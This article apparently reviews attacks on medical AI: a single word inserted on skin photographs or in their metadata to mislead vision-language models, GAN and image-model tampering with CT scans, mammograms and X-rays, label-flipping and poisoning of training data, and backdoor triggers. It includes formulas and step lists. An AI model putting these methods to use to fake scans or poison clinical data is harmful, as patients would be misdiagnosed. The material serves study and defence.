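| Unaltered | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| Word on the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Word in the metadata | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
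| Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before the attack, the three models diagnosed about 60% of the lesions correctly, while guessing would get half right. Gemini had already called 22 of the 26 melanomas benign, so inserting the word "benign" could make it miss only the other four. Depending on the model, the inserted word turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one for 30 to 33 of the 52 lesions. Accuracy fell to almost zero, but for many lesions the word matched a diagnosis that was already wrong.

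Güler and colleagues warn that their result is an upper bound, because their attacker knows the true diagnosis of every lesion and always writes the opposite. An attacker who wrote words at random would often write the correct diagnosis. But an attacker who wants the same answer every time does not need to know the diagnosis. The dishonest dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario would write "malign" on every photograph. In Güler and colleagues' experiment, that word made the models call practically every harmless mole malignant.

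The attack left almost no sign in the rest of the output. The models also had to give details such as the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, and their average accuracy on these fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%. Their stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. Repeating the question didn't reveal the attack either. On unaltered images, the models gave inconsistent answers over three attempts for 15–25% of the lesions, but with the inserted word they repeated the same wrong answer 98–100% of the time. A user who trusts consistent answers would therefore trust the manipulated ones more.

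A doctor looking at the image might well notice a word in the corner, but not one in the metadata. Güler and colleagues couldn't see how the web interfaces process uploaded files, so they don't know how the metadata reached the model. They proposed stripping metadata and detecting text on images, but tested neither.

It is also debatable whether a model that relies on a label has malfunctioned. Hospitals write useful text on images, such as "left" and "right", and a model that used none of it would make other mistakes. But these models gave a single unexplained word more weight than the lesion itself, which can cause errors even without an attacker. Güler and colleagues mention screenshots from teaching files and file names carried over from earlier reports, either of which could contain a diagnosis.

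The table lists the general and medical vision-language models in these tests.

| Study | Change to the input | Medical images | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Perturbation in the background | 1,000 images of several types | InternVL, Qwen2.5-VL, BioMedLlama-Vision, MedVLM-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perturbation concentrated on captioned regions | 100 chest X-rays | GPT-4.1 |
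| Güler and colleagues | One word on the image or in the metadata | 52 skin photographs | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-5.4, but only with everyday photographs. Using three surrogate encoders and random transformations of the image during the attack, they reported a success rate of 81.7%, slightly above the 80.0% for the older GPT-4o, so on that evidence newer models had not become harder to attack. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) tested inserted text, previously used on cancer images, in surgery. The developers of the three models in the skin study have released newer versions since April, and Güler and colleagues caution that such updates may change both accuracy and robustness.

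## Can an altered scan deceive the radiologist as well as the model?

Radiologists can still read a perturbed image correctly, but a scan altered to add or remove a tumour can mislead them as well as the model. In experiments, radiologists have misread such scans and have often failed to recognize them as fake. But most of the experiments involved only a few radiologists, who had little information besides the image.

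### Right about the picture, wrong about the patient

Suppose the Singapore polyclinic's model labels a diseased lung "normal". If a perturbation caused the error, the disease is still visible on the X-ray, and the radiologist who reports on the image by the next day will probably find it. If someone has edited the disease out of the stored file, the radiologist also sees a healthy lung, and the model appears to have been right. To deceive the radiologist this way, the attacker must alter the copy that the radiologist reads, not just the one sent to the model.

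*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) compares how easily a reviewing doctor would catch different attacks. An adversarial patch is often obvious. Faint noise may be invisible, but the model's false diagnosis doesn't match what the doctor sees. A completely fake image may conflict with the patient's history or earlier scans. The paper considers it harder to catch a change to the small area that matters for the diagnosis when the rest of the image is the patient's own.

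Bortsova and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial attack" for changes that aim to preserve the medical content. This fits the usual definition of a successful attack, in which the model's answer differs from the correct label. Once an attacker has edited a tumour out of a scan, "healthy" is the correct label for the image, and a model that gives this answer is wrong only about the patient. Developers can't fix this with a better classifier, and a more accurate one might even be easier to deceive.

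They left tampering out of their experiments because, in 2020, they thought it was hard to make synthetic changes look realistic and to control which structures changed. They also thought the software might need a large training set. Small, bounded noise avoids these problems, so they considered it the more likely attack. This argument is much weaker now that anyone can edit an X-ray by typing a request to a commercial image model.

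### Filling a hole in a lung scan

Even in 2019, *CT-GAN*, a program that adds or removes lung cancer on CT scans, needed fairly little training data. Its developers used a free public collection of 888 scans.

A CT scan is a stack of slices made up of three-dimensional pixels called voxels. A lung scan can have more than 157 million voxels, far too many for the networks of the time to generate at once, so the program changes only a small part of the scan. It cuts out a block around the chosen spot, rescales it to a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels and blanks out the central 16 × 16 × 16. A neural network then fills the hole, using the real tissue around it to connect the new content to nearby structures such as the lung wall.

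The network is the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It fills the hole, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish filled cubes from original ones. Training improves both together until the generator's output is hard to tell from real tissue.

The researchers trained one GAN to add cancer and another to remove it. The first was trained only on cubes with nodules (round lumps) at least 10 mm across, so it fills any hole with a large nodule. The collection had only 169 suitable cubes, so the researchers flipped, shifted and rotated them to make 11,323 training samples. The second was trained only on harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it fills the hole with nearly normal tissue. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

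After the cube is back at its original scale, the program blends it into the scan voxel by voxel:

$$\text{result} = W\,x + (1 - W)\,y$$

Here $x$ is the generated cube, $y$ is the original, and $W$ is a weight between 0 and 1. $W$ is largest for dense tissue near the centre and falls towards the edges, so there is no visible seam. Rescaling leaves the new tissue too smooth, so the program adds random noise to match the rest of the scan.

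None of this requires the weights of the hospital's model or a surrogate model. In an authorised hospital test, the researchers also showed that an attacker could alter scans in transit.

### Three radiologists, before and after a warning

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 100 scans for *CT-GAN*, 70 of them tampered. In the blind trial they diagnosed the patients without knowing about the tampering. Before the second trial the researchers told them about the attack and asked them to find the fake and removed nodules.

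| | Blind trial | Warned trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with cancer added | 30 | 5 |
| Scans with cancer removed | 30 | 5 |
| Authentic scans | 20 | 10 |
| Radiologists deceived by added cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Radiologists deceived by removed cancer | 94% | 87% |

In the blind trial, the radiologists gave the right diagnosis in 59 of 60 readings of authentic scans. They spent about ten minutes on each scan, and only one mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a nodule had been. They agreed that all the added cancers needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

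The researchers also tested the screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017, and reported that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. But in their detailed results, the model still found cancer in four of the 30 scans from which it had been removed, and the radiologists did so in nine of 90 readings. That would make the success rate for removals 87% against the model and 90% against the radiologists, instead of the reported 100% and 94%.

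The percentages after the warning are much less certain. With five scans of each kind and three readers, 60% is nine of 15 readings and 87% is 13. Even if we treat the readings as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 36% to 80% and 62% to 96%. The readings are not independent, because all three radiologists read the same scans.

A warning seems to help less with removals, probably because a removed nodule leaves nothing to examine. The three radiologists recognized only two of the 30 removals they were scored on, and reported five removals where nothing had been removed. Added nodules were easier to recognize as fake, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them.

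To check whether an attacker needs a GAN, the researchers used software to paste real nodules into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists looked at these along with ten authentic scans of cancer patients. The radiologist identified all ten fakes, mostly from cut-off airways, mismatched noise and visible borders, but also called three of the authentic scans fake. The researchers contrasted this with their own method, which "succeeds nearly every time", but that success rate comes from the blind trial, and this radiologist was looking for fakes. The fair comparison is with the warned trial, where the GAN still did better than pasting but by a smaller margin.

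### Five readers and a mammography model

Zhou and colleagues built a similar attack for mammograms (breast X-rays). They used images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer, and trained a classifier and GANs that inserted cancerous tissue into the images or removed it.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on real test images. The researchers then altered every image and reversed its label, so that a healthy breast with an inserted cancer counted as positive. On the altered images, with the reversed labels, AUROC was 0.94. The classifier therefore distinguished fake cancers from fake healthy breasts better than it distinguished real cancers from real healthy breasts, perhaps because the generators produced exaggerated versions of both.

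Even before the attack, the classifier missed 30 of the 74 images that showed cancer. Altered versions of the 363 images it had diagnosed correctly fooled it in 251 cases (69.1%). Removing the cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and inserting cancer worked on 209 of 319 healthy images.

Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They did not have to make a diagnosis. Afterwards they studied 100 altered images, each next to its original and a picture showing the difference, and judged a new set of 440.

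| Reader's experience | Fakes recognized before training | Fakes recognized after | Real images accepted before training | Real images accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The detection rates mean little without the last two columns. The reader with 13 years of experience recognized more fakes after training but accepted only half of the real mammograms as real, which would be unworkable in a clinic. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The least experienced reader was close to guessing before the training and recognized even fewer fakes after it. Judging by these numbers, education is a weak safeguard, though Zhou and colleagues thought it showed promise.

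The reader with seven years of experience correctly identified 71% of the fakes and 94% of the real images, so the alterations left visible traces. Conditions were less favourable than in a clinic because the researchers had reduced the images to roughly half their original width and height, and the readers spent only seven to 19 seconds on each one in the first test.

### Fake X-rays from a text prompt

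Attackers no longer have to train a network. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made fake X-rays with two general-purpose image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They gave each model the findings from 320 real reports of an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia, and asked it to draw an X-ray to match each report. In half the cases the model worked from the text alone, and in the other half it used the text to add the disease to a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age.

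Four radiologists with four to 20 years of experience judged the resulting 1,280 synthetic X-rays and the 320 real ones, one at a time. They recognized 56.1% of the images made from text alone as synthetic, but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. The rate was lowest, at 30.2%, when OpenAI's model started from a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. Fake collapsed lungs were the easiest to spot, possibly because the models have trouble drawing the fine line at the edge of the lung.

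Each radiologist then saw the edited images they had missed, each next to the real X-ray whose report had supplied the prompt, and had to pick the fake. They were right 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Individual radiologists ranged from 61% to 98%. A clinic would rarely have such a comparison image, though it may have an earlier X-ray of the same patient.

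Wang and colleagues worried that people could turn their own normal X-rays into evidence of illness for an insurance or disability claim. A commercial image model greatly lowers the preparation cost in the break-even formula. An edited X-ray may also pass identity checks that would catch an image of somebody else, because it starts from the claimant's own body, but this is uncertain because these models tend to redraw the whole picture. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the edited X-rays scored 0.68 and 0.61 on average against the originals, and the added disease may not account for all of the difference.

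Specialist image-editing models can make more precise changes. *RoentMod* (2025) combines the weights of two existing image-generating diffusion models, without additional training, to change a real chest X-ray according to a text prompt. Board-certified radiologists checked the output, and RoentMod's developers use the edited images to test whether diagnostic models rely on misleading shortcuts. The system in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) confines its changes to a chosen area and produced a valid edit for 93.5% of 2,400 requests. Its developers warn against presenting the images as authentic clinical records.

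The study with the most radiologists, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, used entirely synthetic X-rays instead of altered ones. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, 17 radiologists from six countries saw 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or by RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays. They first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 said that some images were AI-generated.

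Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Their individual accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. Four AI models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 57% and 85% on the same images, so they were not a reliable substitute for the radiologists. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with smooth bones and very symmetrical lungs.

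The radiologists diagnosed about 92% of both the fake and the real images correctly, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, so they generally saw the disease that the fakes were meant to show. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that one in five of the AI-generated X-rays went undetected.

### Diffusion attacks that should leave the diagnosis alone

Diffusion models can also produce something close to a perturbation. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compressed a real X-ray into a short numerical code, added noise to the code and had a diffusion model reconstruct the image, guided by a text prompt. One word of the prompt is a placeholder with no fixed meaning, and the attack adjusts how the software encodes the prompt until the classifier gives a wrong answer on the reconstructed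 X-ray. The attack does not change the weights of the diffusion model or the classifier.

Instead of limiting how much each pixel could change, the researchers favoured rebuilt images that resembled the originals. They asked a clinician whether the diagnosis had changed.

Pal and colleagues tested the new attack on three classifiers for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and three for many diseases at once. AUROC fell from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56 for atelectasis, and from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49 for the multi-disease task. They reported that the attack was more damaging than FGSM or PGD, but their PGD attack was surprisingly weak, lowering the AUROC of one atelectasis model only from 0.756 to 0.745. In the white-box experiments by Finlayson's group, PGD lowered AUROC to 0.000 on every task. The new attack may look better on a chest X-ray than PGD does, but the claim that it is stronger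 is doubtful.

The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since doctors don't always read the same X-ray the same way twice. In the other cases, the attack altered the apparent disease and produced a tampered scan, although the researchers had intended to preserve the content. Without a limit on pixel changes, only a doctor's judgement can separate tampered scans from those whose content was preserved. Pal and colleagues call their assessment initial and say it needs more radiologists.

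### How different is a real clinic?

*CT-GAN* argues that more radiologists would probably not have changed its results, because the three it used agreed closely with one another. That is reasonable for the blind trial, where nearly every reading had the same result. It is much less convincing for radiologists who know about the attack, since the share of fakes that individual mammography readers recognized ranged from 29% to 71%.

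All these studies also used a far higher proportion of fakes than a hospital could plausibly receive. Fakes made up 80% of the images in Wang and colleagues' test, which may have made the readers more suspicious. If instead one X-ray in 1,000 were an edited fake, and radiologists performed as they did in that study, then among 100,000 X-rays they would correctly flag 34 of the 100 fakes, but also about 7,600 real ones. Only about one in 220 flagged X-rays would be fake, and a busy department would soon stop investigating them.

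Other features of the experiments favoured the attacker. The CT readers were looking only for lung nodules, and the scans with removals had originally contained at least one nodule of 10 to 16 mm. None of the experiments asked radiologists to diagnose a patient from a tampered scan together with earlier scans, symptoms and laboratory results. A tumour that vanished between scans without treatment would make most doctors look again, but a patient at a first screening has no earlier scan for comparison.

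Later tests would contradict an added cancer more often than a removed one. A doctor who sees a large nodule orders another scan or a biopsy. A biopsy of healthy tissue should find no cancer, but the patient will already have had the procedure. A patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan may get no further tests until symptoms appear. The CT-GAN paper points out that doctors sometimes treat based on a scan alone, and that some real lesions don't show up on other tests, so a negative result may not expose the fake. It also reports that an added nodule can be made to grow from one scan to the next, though an attacker would have to alter the follow-up scans as well.

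## What does corrupted training data do to a medical classifier?

A tampered scan misleads whoever reads it, and if the hospital later adds it to a training set, it can also distort a model's answers for other patients. An attacker can also corrupt a model with an unedited X-ray that has the wrong label, an invented case, or a correctly labeled image with slightly altered pixels. Unlike a backdoor, these attacks don't need a trigger, so the attacker has nothing left to do after training.

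### Flipped labels

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker changes: the labels, the images, or both, which includes inventing whole cases. Changing labels takes the least skill, and its effect on an idealized classifier is easy to calculate. Suppose that images like $x$ show disease with probability $p(x)$, and that a model with plenty of data learns exactly this probability. An attacker relabels a random share $r$ of the diseased images as healthy. The model then learns

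$$p'(x) = (1-r)\,p(x)$$

If an attacker relabels a quarter of the pneumonia X-rays in the training data as normal, an X-ray with a 90% chance of showing pneumonia scores 0.675, which is still positive at a cut-off of 0.5. If the attacker relabels half of them, the score falls to 0.45 and the model classifies the X-ray as normal. An X-ray with a 60% chance of showing pneumonia is already classified as normal when the attacker relabels 20%.

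If the attacker flips labels at the same rate in every group of patients, developers can repair most of the damage. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the patients' ranking and the AUROC don't change, and a lower cut-off restores the original classifications. Flipping labels in only one group is worse, because no single cut-off then suits both that group and everyone else.

Random label flips in all directions do less harm than one might expect. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly assigned wrong labels to up to 20% of a set of handwritten digits. Each digit has nine possible wrong labels, so even at 20%, only about 2% of the sevens carry any particular wrong label, and the right one remains by far the most common. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point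 of accuracy. Logistic regression lost seven, falling from 90% to 83%. Results were similar for small pictures of clothing. Khan and Abusaqer didn't test deep networks or medical images.

### Inserted cases

*Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) reports an early medical experiment in which the attacker generates artificial cases and adds them to the training set, leaving the genuine cases unchanged. The attacker can aim for a particular error, such as making one diagnosis more likely, or for as many errors as possible.

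The method worked on six learning algorithms and five healthcare data sets. It needed only summary statistics of the training data, and in some cases it worked without any access to the data, though less well. It could also attack data sets that keep growing, such as a hospital's archive. The study established that poisoning was possible in healthcare, but it did not attack deep networks that read medical images, so it did not show how many false cases would corrupt an X-ray model.

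### Altered images with correct labels

A doctor who checks the training labels might catch a flipped one. To get past that check, an attacker can leave the label correct and change the image. One such method, feature collision, aims to make the model misclassify a single chosen image. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, give its formula:

$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|_2^2$$

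In a medical version, $x_t$ might be a photograph of one patient's melanoma, and $x_b$ a photograph of somebody else's harmless mole. The function $f$ turns an image into the features that the network uses to classify it. The first term pulls the altered image $x_p$ towards the melanoma's features, the second keeps it looking like the mole, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A doctor sees a harmless mole and labels it "benign". The model then learns to classify images with these features as benign, so it may classify the melanoma as benign too.

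Schwarzschild and colleagues tested feature collision and five other attacks, some of them backdoors, on everyday photographs. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in a set-up like the original one, with 50 altered images, but 51% of the time when training included the usual random flips and crops. When the researchers mirrored the target photograph, the success rate was 7%. The attacker therefore needs the exact image file that the model will later read, and a new photograph of the same melanoma would probably defeat the attack. Some of the altered pictures were also unconvincing. One labeled "cat" was unrecognizable, and a doctor would be unlikely to accept a medical image as distorted as that.

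Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, altered skin photographs in the training data with Nightshade, a tool for spoiling pictures that companies might use for training without consent. Their ResNet-50 had lower precision and recall after training on the altered images. They didn't report what share of the images they had altered, so we can learn little from the result about how much poisoned data a skin classifier can tolerate.

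### Who could change the training data?

Training data passes through many hands, and each person or institution can change different parts of it.

| Who | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels of the images they read | A second reader may disagree |
| Contributing hospital, or one of its staff | Images and labels that the hospital sends | No control over other hospitals' data |
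| Curator of a public collection | Any image or label, including those in the test set | Outsiders can inspect the collection |
| Participant in federated training | Its own images and labels, and the updates it sends to the shared model | Cannot see other participants' data |

In their review *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider routine insider access the most feasible route to poisoning training data. They name radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators, whose jobs already let them handle the data. These insiders need no access to the model's code or to the computers that train it. Abtahi and colleagues also imagine an outsider who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms, but they have low confidence in this scenario. The attack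 would corrupt written records, not images.

Federated training makes the images harder to inspect, because they never leave the hospital. Abtahi and colleagues give an example in which 50 hospitals together hold a million samples, and one hospital has 250 poisoned ones. These make up 0.025% of all the data but, if the hospitals hold equal amounts, 1.25% of that hospital's data, which is all it uses to compute its model update. Averaging the updates from all 50 hospitals then dilutes the effect, though a dishonest hospital could try to get around this by altering its update directly.

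The curator of a public collection has the most power, because developers often test a model on images from the same collection. If the curator has also flipped the same kind of label in the test set, the model's missed diagnoses count as correct.

### Pneumonia labels flipped in one group

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested label flipping aimed at particular groups of patients. The attacker they assume wants to affect patients' health, not collect a payment, and needs access only to the labels. A list of patients' ages and sexes would help but isn't essential, since other models can predict both from a chest X-ray.

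The researchers used a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays labeled for signs of pneumonia, and trained DenseNet-121 networks on about 18,500 of them. They attacked 17 groups, one at a time: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. In each group they relabeled 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pneumonia cases as "no finding". They changed labels in the training data and in the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, but not in the test data.

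Patients aged 20 or younger made up only 6% of the training set. At a flip rate of 50%, the model's miss rate for pneumonia was still 4 percentage points lower in this group than in patients overall. At 75%, it was 5 points higher. The group's miss rate rose significantly between flip rates of 0% and 75%, but neither its AUROC nor the model's overall performance changed significantly.

A model can miss many more patients at the same AUROC, as the formula for flipped labels predicts. The scores of all the young patients shrink by about the same factor, so the sick ones still rank above the healthy ones, but more of the sick ones fall below the cut-off. A developer who checks only AUROC, even separately for each age group, could overlook the attack.

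With every label flipped, the AUROC for young patients was only 0.05 below the overall figure, although the formula predicts that the model would be unable to recognize pneumonia in them at all. The model presumably still applied some of what it had learned from adult cases.

To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues measured the gap between each group's miss rate and the overall miss rate as the flip rate rose, and fitted a logistic curve to it. The slope of the curve is the group's vulnerability score. A positive score means the group's miss rate rises relative to the overall rate as the attacker flips more labels.

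| Group attacked | Share of training images | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 3.91 |
| Men | 56% | 3.59 |
| Age 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 |
| Age 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 |
| Age 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 |
| Age 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 |

(The researchers left out patients over 80 because there were too few of them.)

The middle-aged group was the hardest to single out, probably because a 50-year-old's chest looks so much like a 65-year-old's that the model can't confine the error to one age band. Consistent with this, an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also harmed those aged 40 to 60, who scored 1.74. The group's size doesn't explain the difficulty, as women make up an equally large share. An attack on girls and young women missed its target altogether. They scored −0.18, while males of the same age, who were not targeted, scored 1.99.

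These spillovers weaken the claim that the attacks are highly selective, and the figures by sex don't support it either. When the attack targeted women, men had a score of −3.91, which the researchers took as a sign that it had spared men. But the overall miss rate averages both sexes, so if women's miss rate is above it, men's must be below it, even if the attack harmed men too.

The bias carried over to other hospitals' images. On two outside collections with 191,023 and 230,711 X-rays, the attack on women produced scores of 3.18 and 3.12. The attack on the youngest group did not carry over, because those collections contain no children. With two other network designs, the youngest group was again the most vulnerable and the middle-aged group the least, but men had a higher score than women.

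The same bias can arise without an attacker. If doctors or labelling software miss pneumonia more often in one group, the training set will contain the same kind of wrong labels.

### How the average hides a small group

An invented example shows why overall performance barely moves. Suppose 1,000 patients in a test set have pneumonia and 50 of them, or 5%, belong to the targeted group. Before the attack, the model finds 80% of the cases in every group, which makes 800. The attack then cuts sensitivity in the targeted group to 40%. The model still finds 760 of the other 950 patients, but only 20 of the 50:

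$$\frac{760 + 20}{1000} = 78\%$$

Overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 78%, but the number of missed patients in the group triples from 10 to 30.

A developer could easily mistake that two-point drop for chance. With 1,000 diseased patients, a model with a true sensitivity of 80% will score between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of tests. The 40-point drop within the group is much harder to miss, because even with only 50 patients, chance variation is about 11 points either way.

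The attack that Kulkarni and colleagues call "undetectable" in their title would therefore escape only a developer who doesn't check the groups separately, or whose test labels are also poisoned. The researchers point out, however, that an attacker could choose a flip rate at which the model performs no worse on the targeted group than on average. If the model did better than average on that group before the attack, as it did on the youngest patients, this would hide real harm. Developers could detect the harm by comparing the model's results for the group with those of a clean model, if they had one.

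### Do 100 to 500 poisoned images suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues make a much stronger claim about how little poisoned data an attacker needs. They write that studies have shown that 100–500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of the training set's size, typically with a success rate of 60% or more. Their table lists a success rate of 70–95% for convolutional networks used on radiology and pathology images, with training sets of 10,000 to a million images.

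That row cites a 2019 journal version of *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in classifiers for handwritten digits and American street signs. The next row gives 200–400 samples for vision transformers that interpret medical images, but cites a 2018 paper, from about two years before researchers introduced the vision transformer. The table describes the experiments as laboratory benchmarks with "some medical imaging datasets", but doesn't name the datasets. A footnote lists ten supplementary references for the whole table, but doesn't link them to specific rows.

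The idea that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share of the training data, comes mainly from research on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This is strong evidence about backdoors in text, but Souly and colleagues didn't test images or attacks without a trigger.

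Abtahi and colleagues also cite Schwarzschild and colleagues, who did find that the percentage of poisoned images is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. When they kept it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, the success rates changed with no consistent trend. Their results also don't show that a fixed number of images is enough. When they put 500 altered images into a standard training set of everyday photographs, the six attacks succeeded between 0.7% and 26% of the time.

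That result also undermines the review's explanation. Abtahi and colleagues reason that 250 poisoned samples, repeated over three to five passes through the data, give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures, which they consider enough for an attack to work however much clean data there is. Schwarzschild and colleagues' networks were trained for 200 passes, with 100,000 exposures to poisoned images, yet most of the attacks rarely worked.

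| Experiment | Poisoned samples | Share of training data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, text with a trigger, largest model | 250 | 0.00016% | Reliable |
| Khan and Abusaqer, digits with a visible trigger and changed labels | About 400 | 5% | 98.6–100% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, photographs, attacker has the pretrained network | 25 | 1% | 5–85% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, photographs, attacker has a different network | 25 | 1% | 6.5–9.5% |
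| Schwarzschild and colleagues, photographs, training from scratch | 500 | 1% | 0.7–26% |

The attacker's knowledge mattered more than the number of images. When the attacker had the victim's pretrained network and the victim changed only its final layer, the best attack had a success rate of 85% with 25 images. Medical developers often start from a public network, so an attacker might well have it, although retraining all of its layers would probably make the attack less reliable. The results differ from Khan and Abusaqer's partly because Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed only small changes to the poisoned images and kept their labels. An attacker who can stamp a visible square on 400 images and relabel them has a much easier task.

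### When the count matters, and when the fraction does

Whether a few hundred samples suffice depends on how much clean data contradicts them. Suppose the training set contains $n_d$ genuine images of a certain kind with the label "diseased", and the attacker adds $n_p$ similar images with the label "healthy". An idealized model learns that such an image shows disease with probability

$$\frac{n_d}{n_d + n_p}$$

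If the attacker adds 250 images and only 100 genuine images resemble the target, the genuine ones make up 29% of the combined set, and the model will call patients with similar images healthy. If there are 10,000 genuine ones, they make up 98%, and the attack has almost no effect. Without a trigger, the attacker therefore needs to supply a sizeable fraction of the images that resemble the target, so a larger clean data set offers protection.

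With a trigger, $n_d$ is close to zero because genuine images don't carry the pattern. Adding clean data therefore doesn't counteract the poison, which would explain why the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the data, mattered in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The formula doesn't give the number of examples a network needs to learn the pattern, which for X-rays may differ from the 250 documents in those experiments.

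Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment fits the fraction rule. Its training set included about 1,070 X-rays of patients aged 20 or under. If a quarter of these showed pneumonia, a flip rate of 75% would mean about 200 changed labels, within the review's range of 100–500. That number is enough only because the group is so small. With ten times as many young patients in the training set, the attacker would need about 2,000 flips for the same effect.

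Abtahi and colleagues open their review with a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider has added 250 poisoned images to a million. If a targeted group supplied 5% of the million images and a fifth of those showed cancer, the training set would contain 10,000 genuine cancer images from that group. The 250 poisoned images would equal 2.5% of that number, half the lowest flip rate that Kulkarni and colleagues tried. An insider who optimized the images might need fewer than one who only flipped labels, but the figure of 250 comes from text poisoned with a trigger that clean data lacks, whereas clean medical images include patients of the targeted age or sex.

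## How do hidden triggers planted during training work?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger that genuine images don't carry. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small black square, and a target label, such as "healthy".
2. The attacker stamps the trigger onto some training images and changes their labels to the target.
3. The developers train the model as usual.
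4. Months or years later, someone stamps the same trigger onto a patient's image, and the model answers "healthy".

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, an early study of backdoors in chest X-ray models, wrote the stamping step as

$$x' = x \cdot (1-m) + r \cdot m$$

where $r$ is the trigger and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. Training then minimizes the sum of two losses:

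$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\ +\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L(f_\theta(B(x)),\,t)$$

$D_c$ contains the unaltered training images, and $D_p$ contains the images the attacker has marked. $B$ is the stamping function, and $t$ is the target label. The developers have a single list of images and labels, so they minimize both losses without knowing that some images are poisoned.

Suppose a training set includes 50 X-rays of pneumonia that carry a black square and the label "healthy". The lungs look like those on thousands of other X-rays labeled "pneumonia", so a model can't learn the "healthy" label from them, but it can learn it from the square. A model fits the whole training set if it labels every X-ray with the square "healthy" and judges the rest by the lungs.

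### Why clean images don't reveal a backdoor

A hypothetical model has a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 95%. Its developers test it on 1,000 unaltered X-rays, half of them from patients with the disease. The model classifies 450 correctly in each half, which satisfies the developers. None of these X-rays carries the trigger, so the test can't measure the attack success rate. If an attacker stamps the trigger onto the 500 X-rays that show disease, the model classifies 475 of them as healthy and detects disease in only 25, compared with 450 without the trigger.

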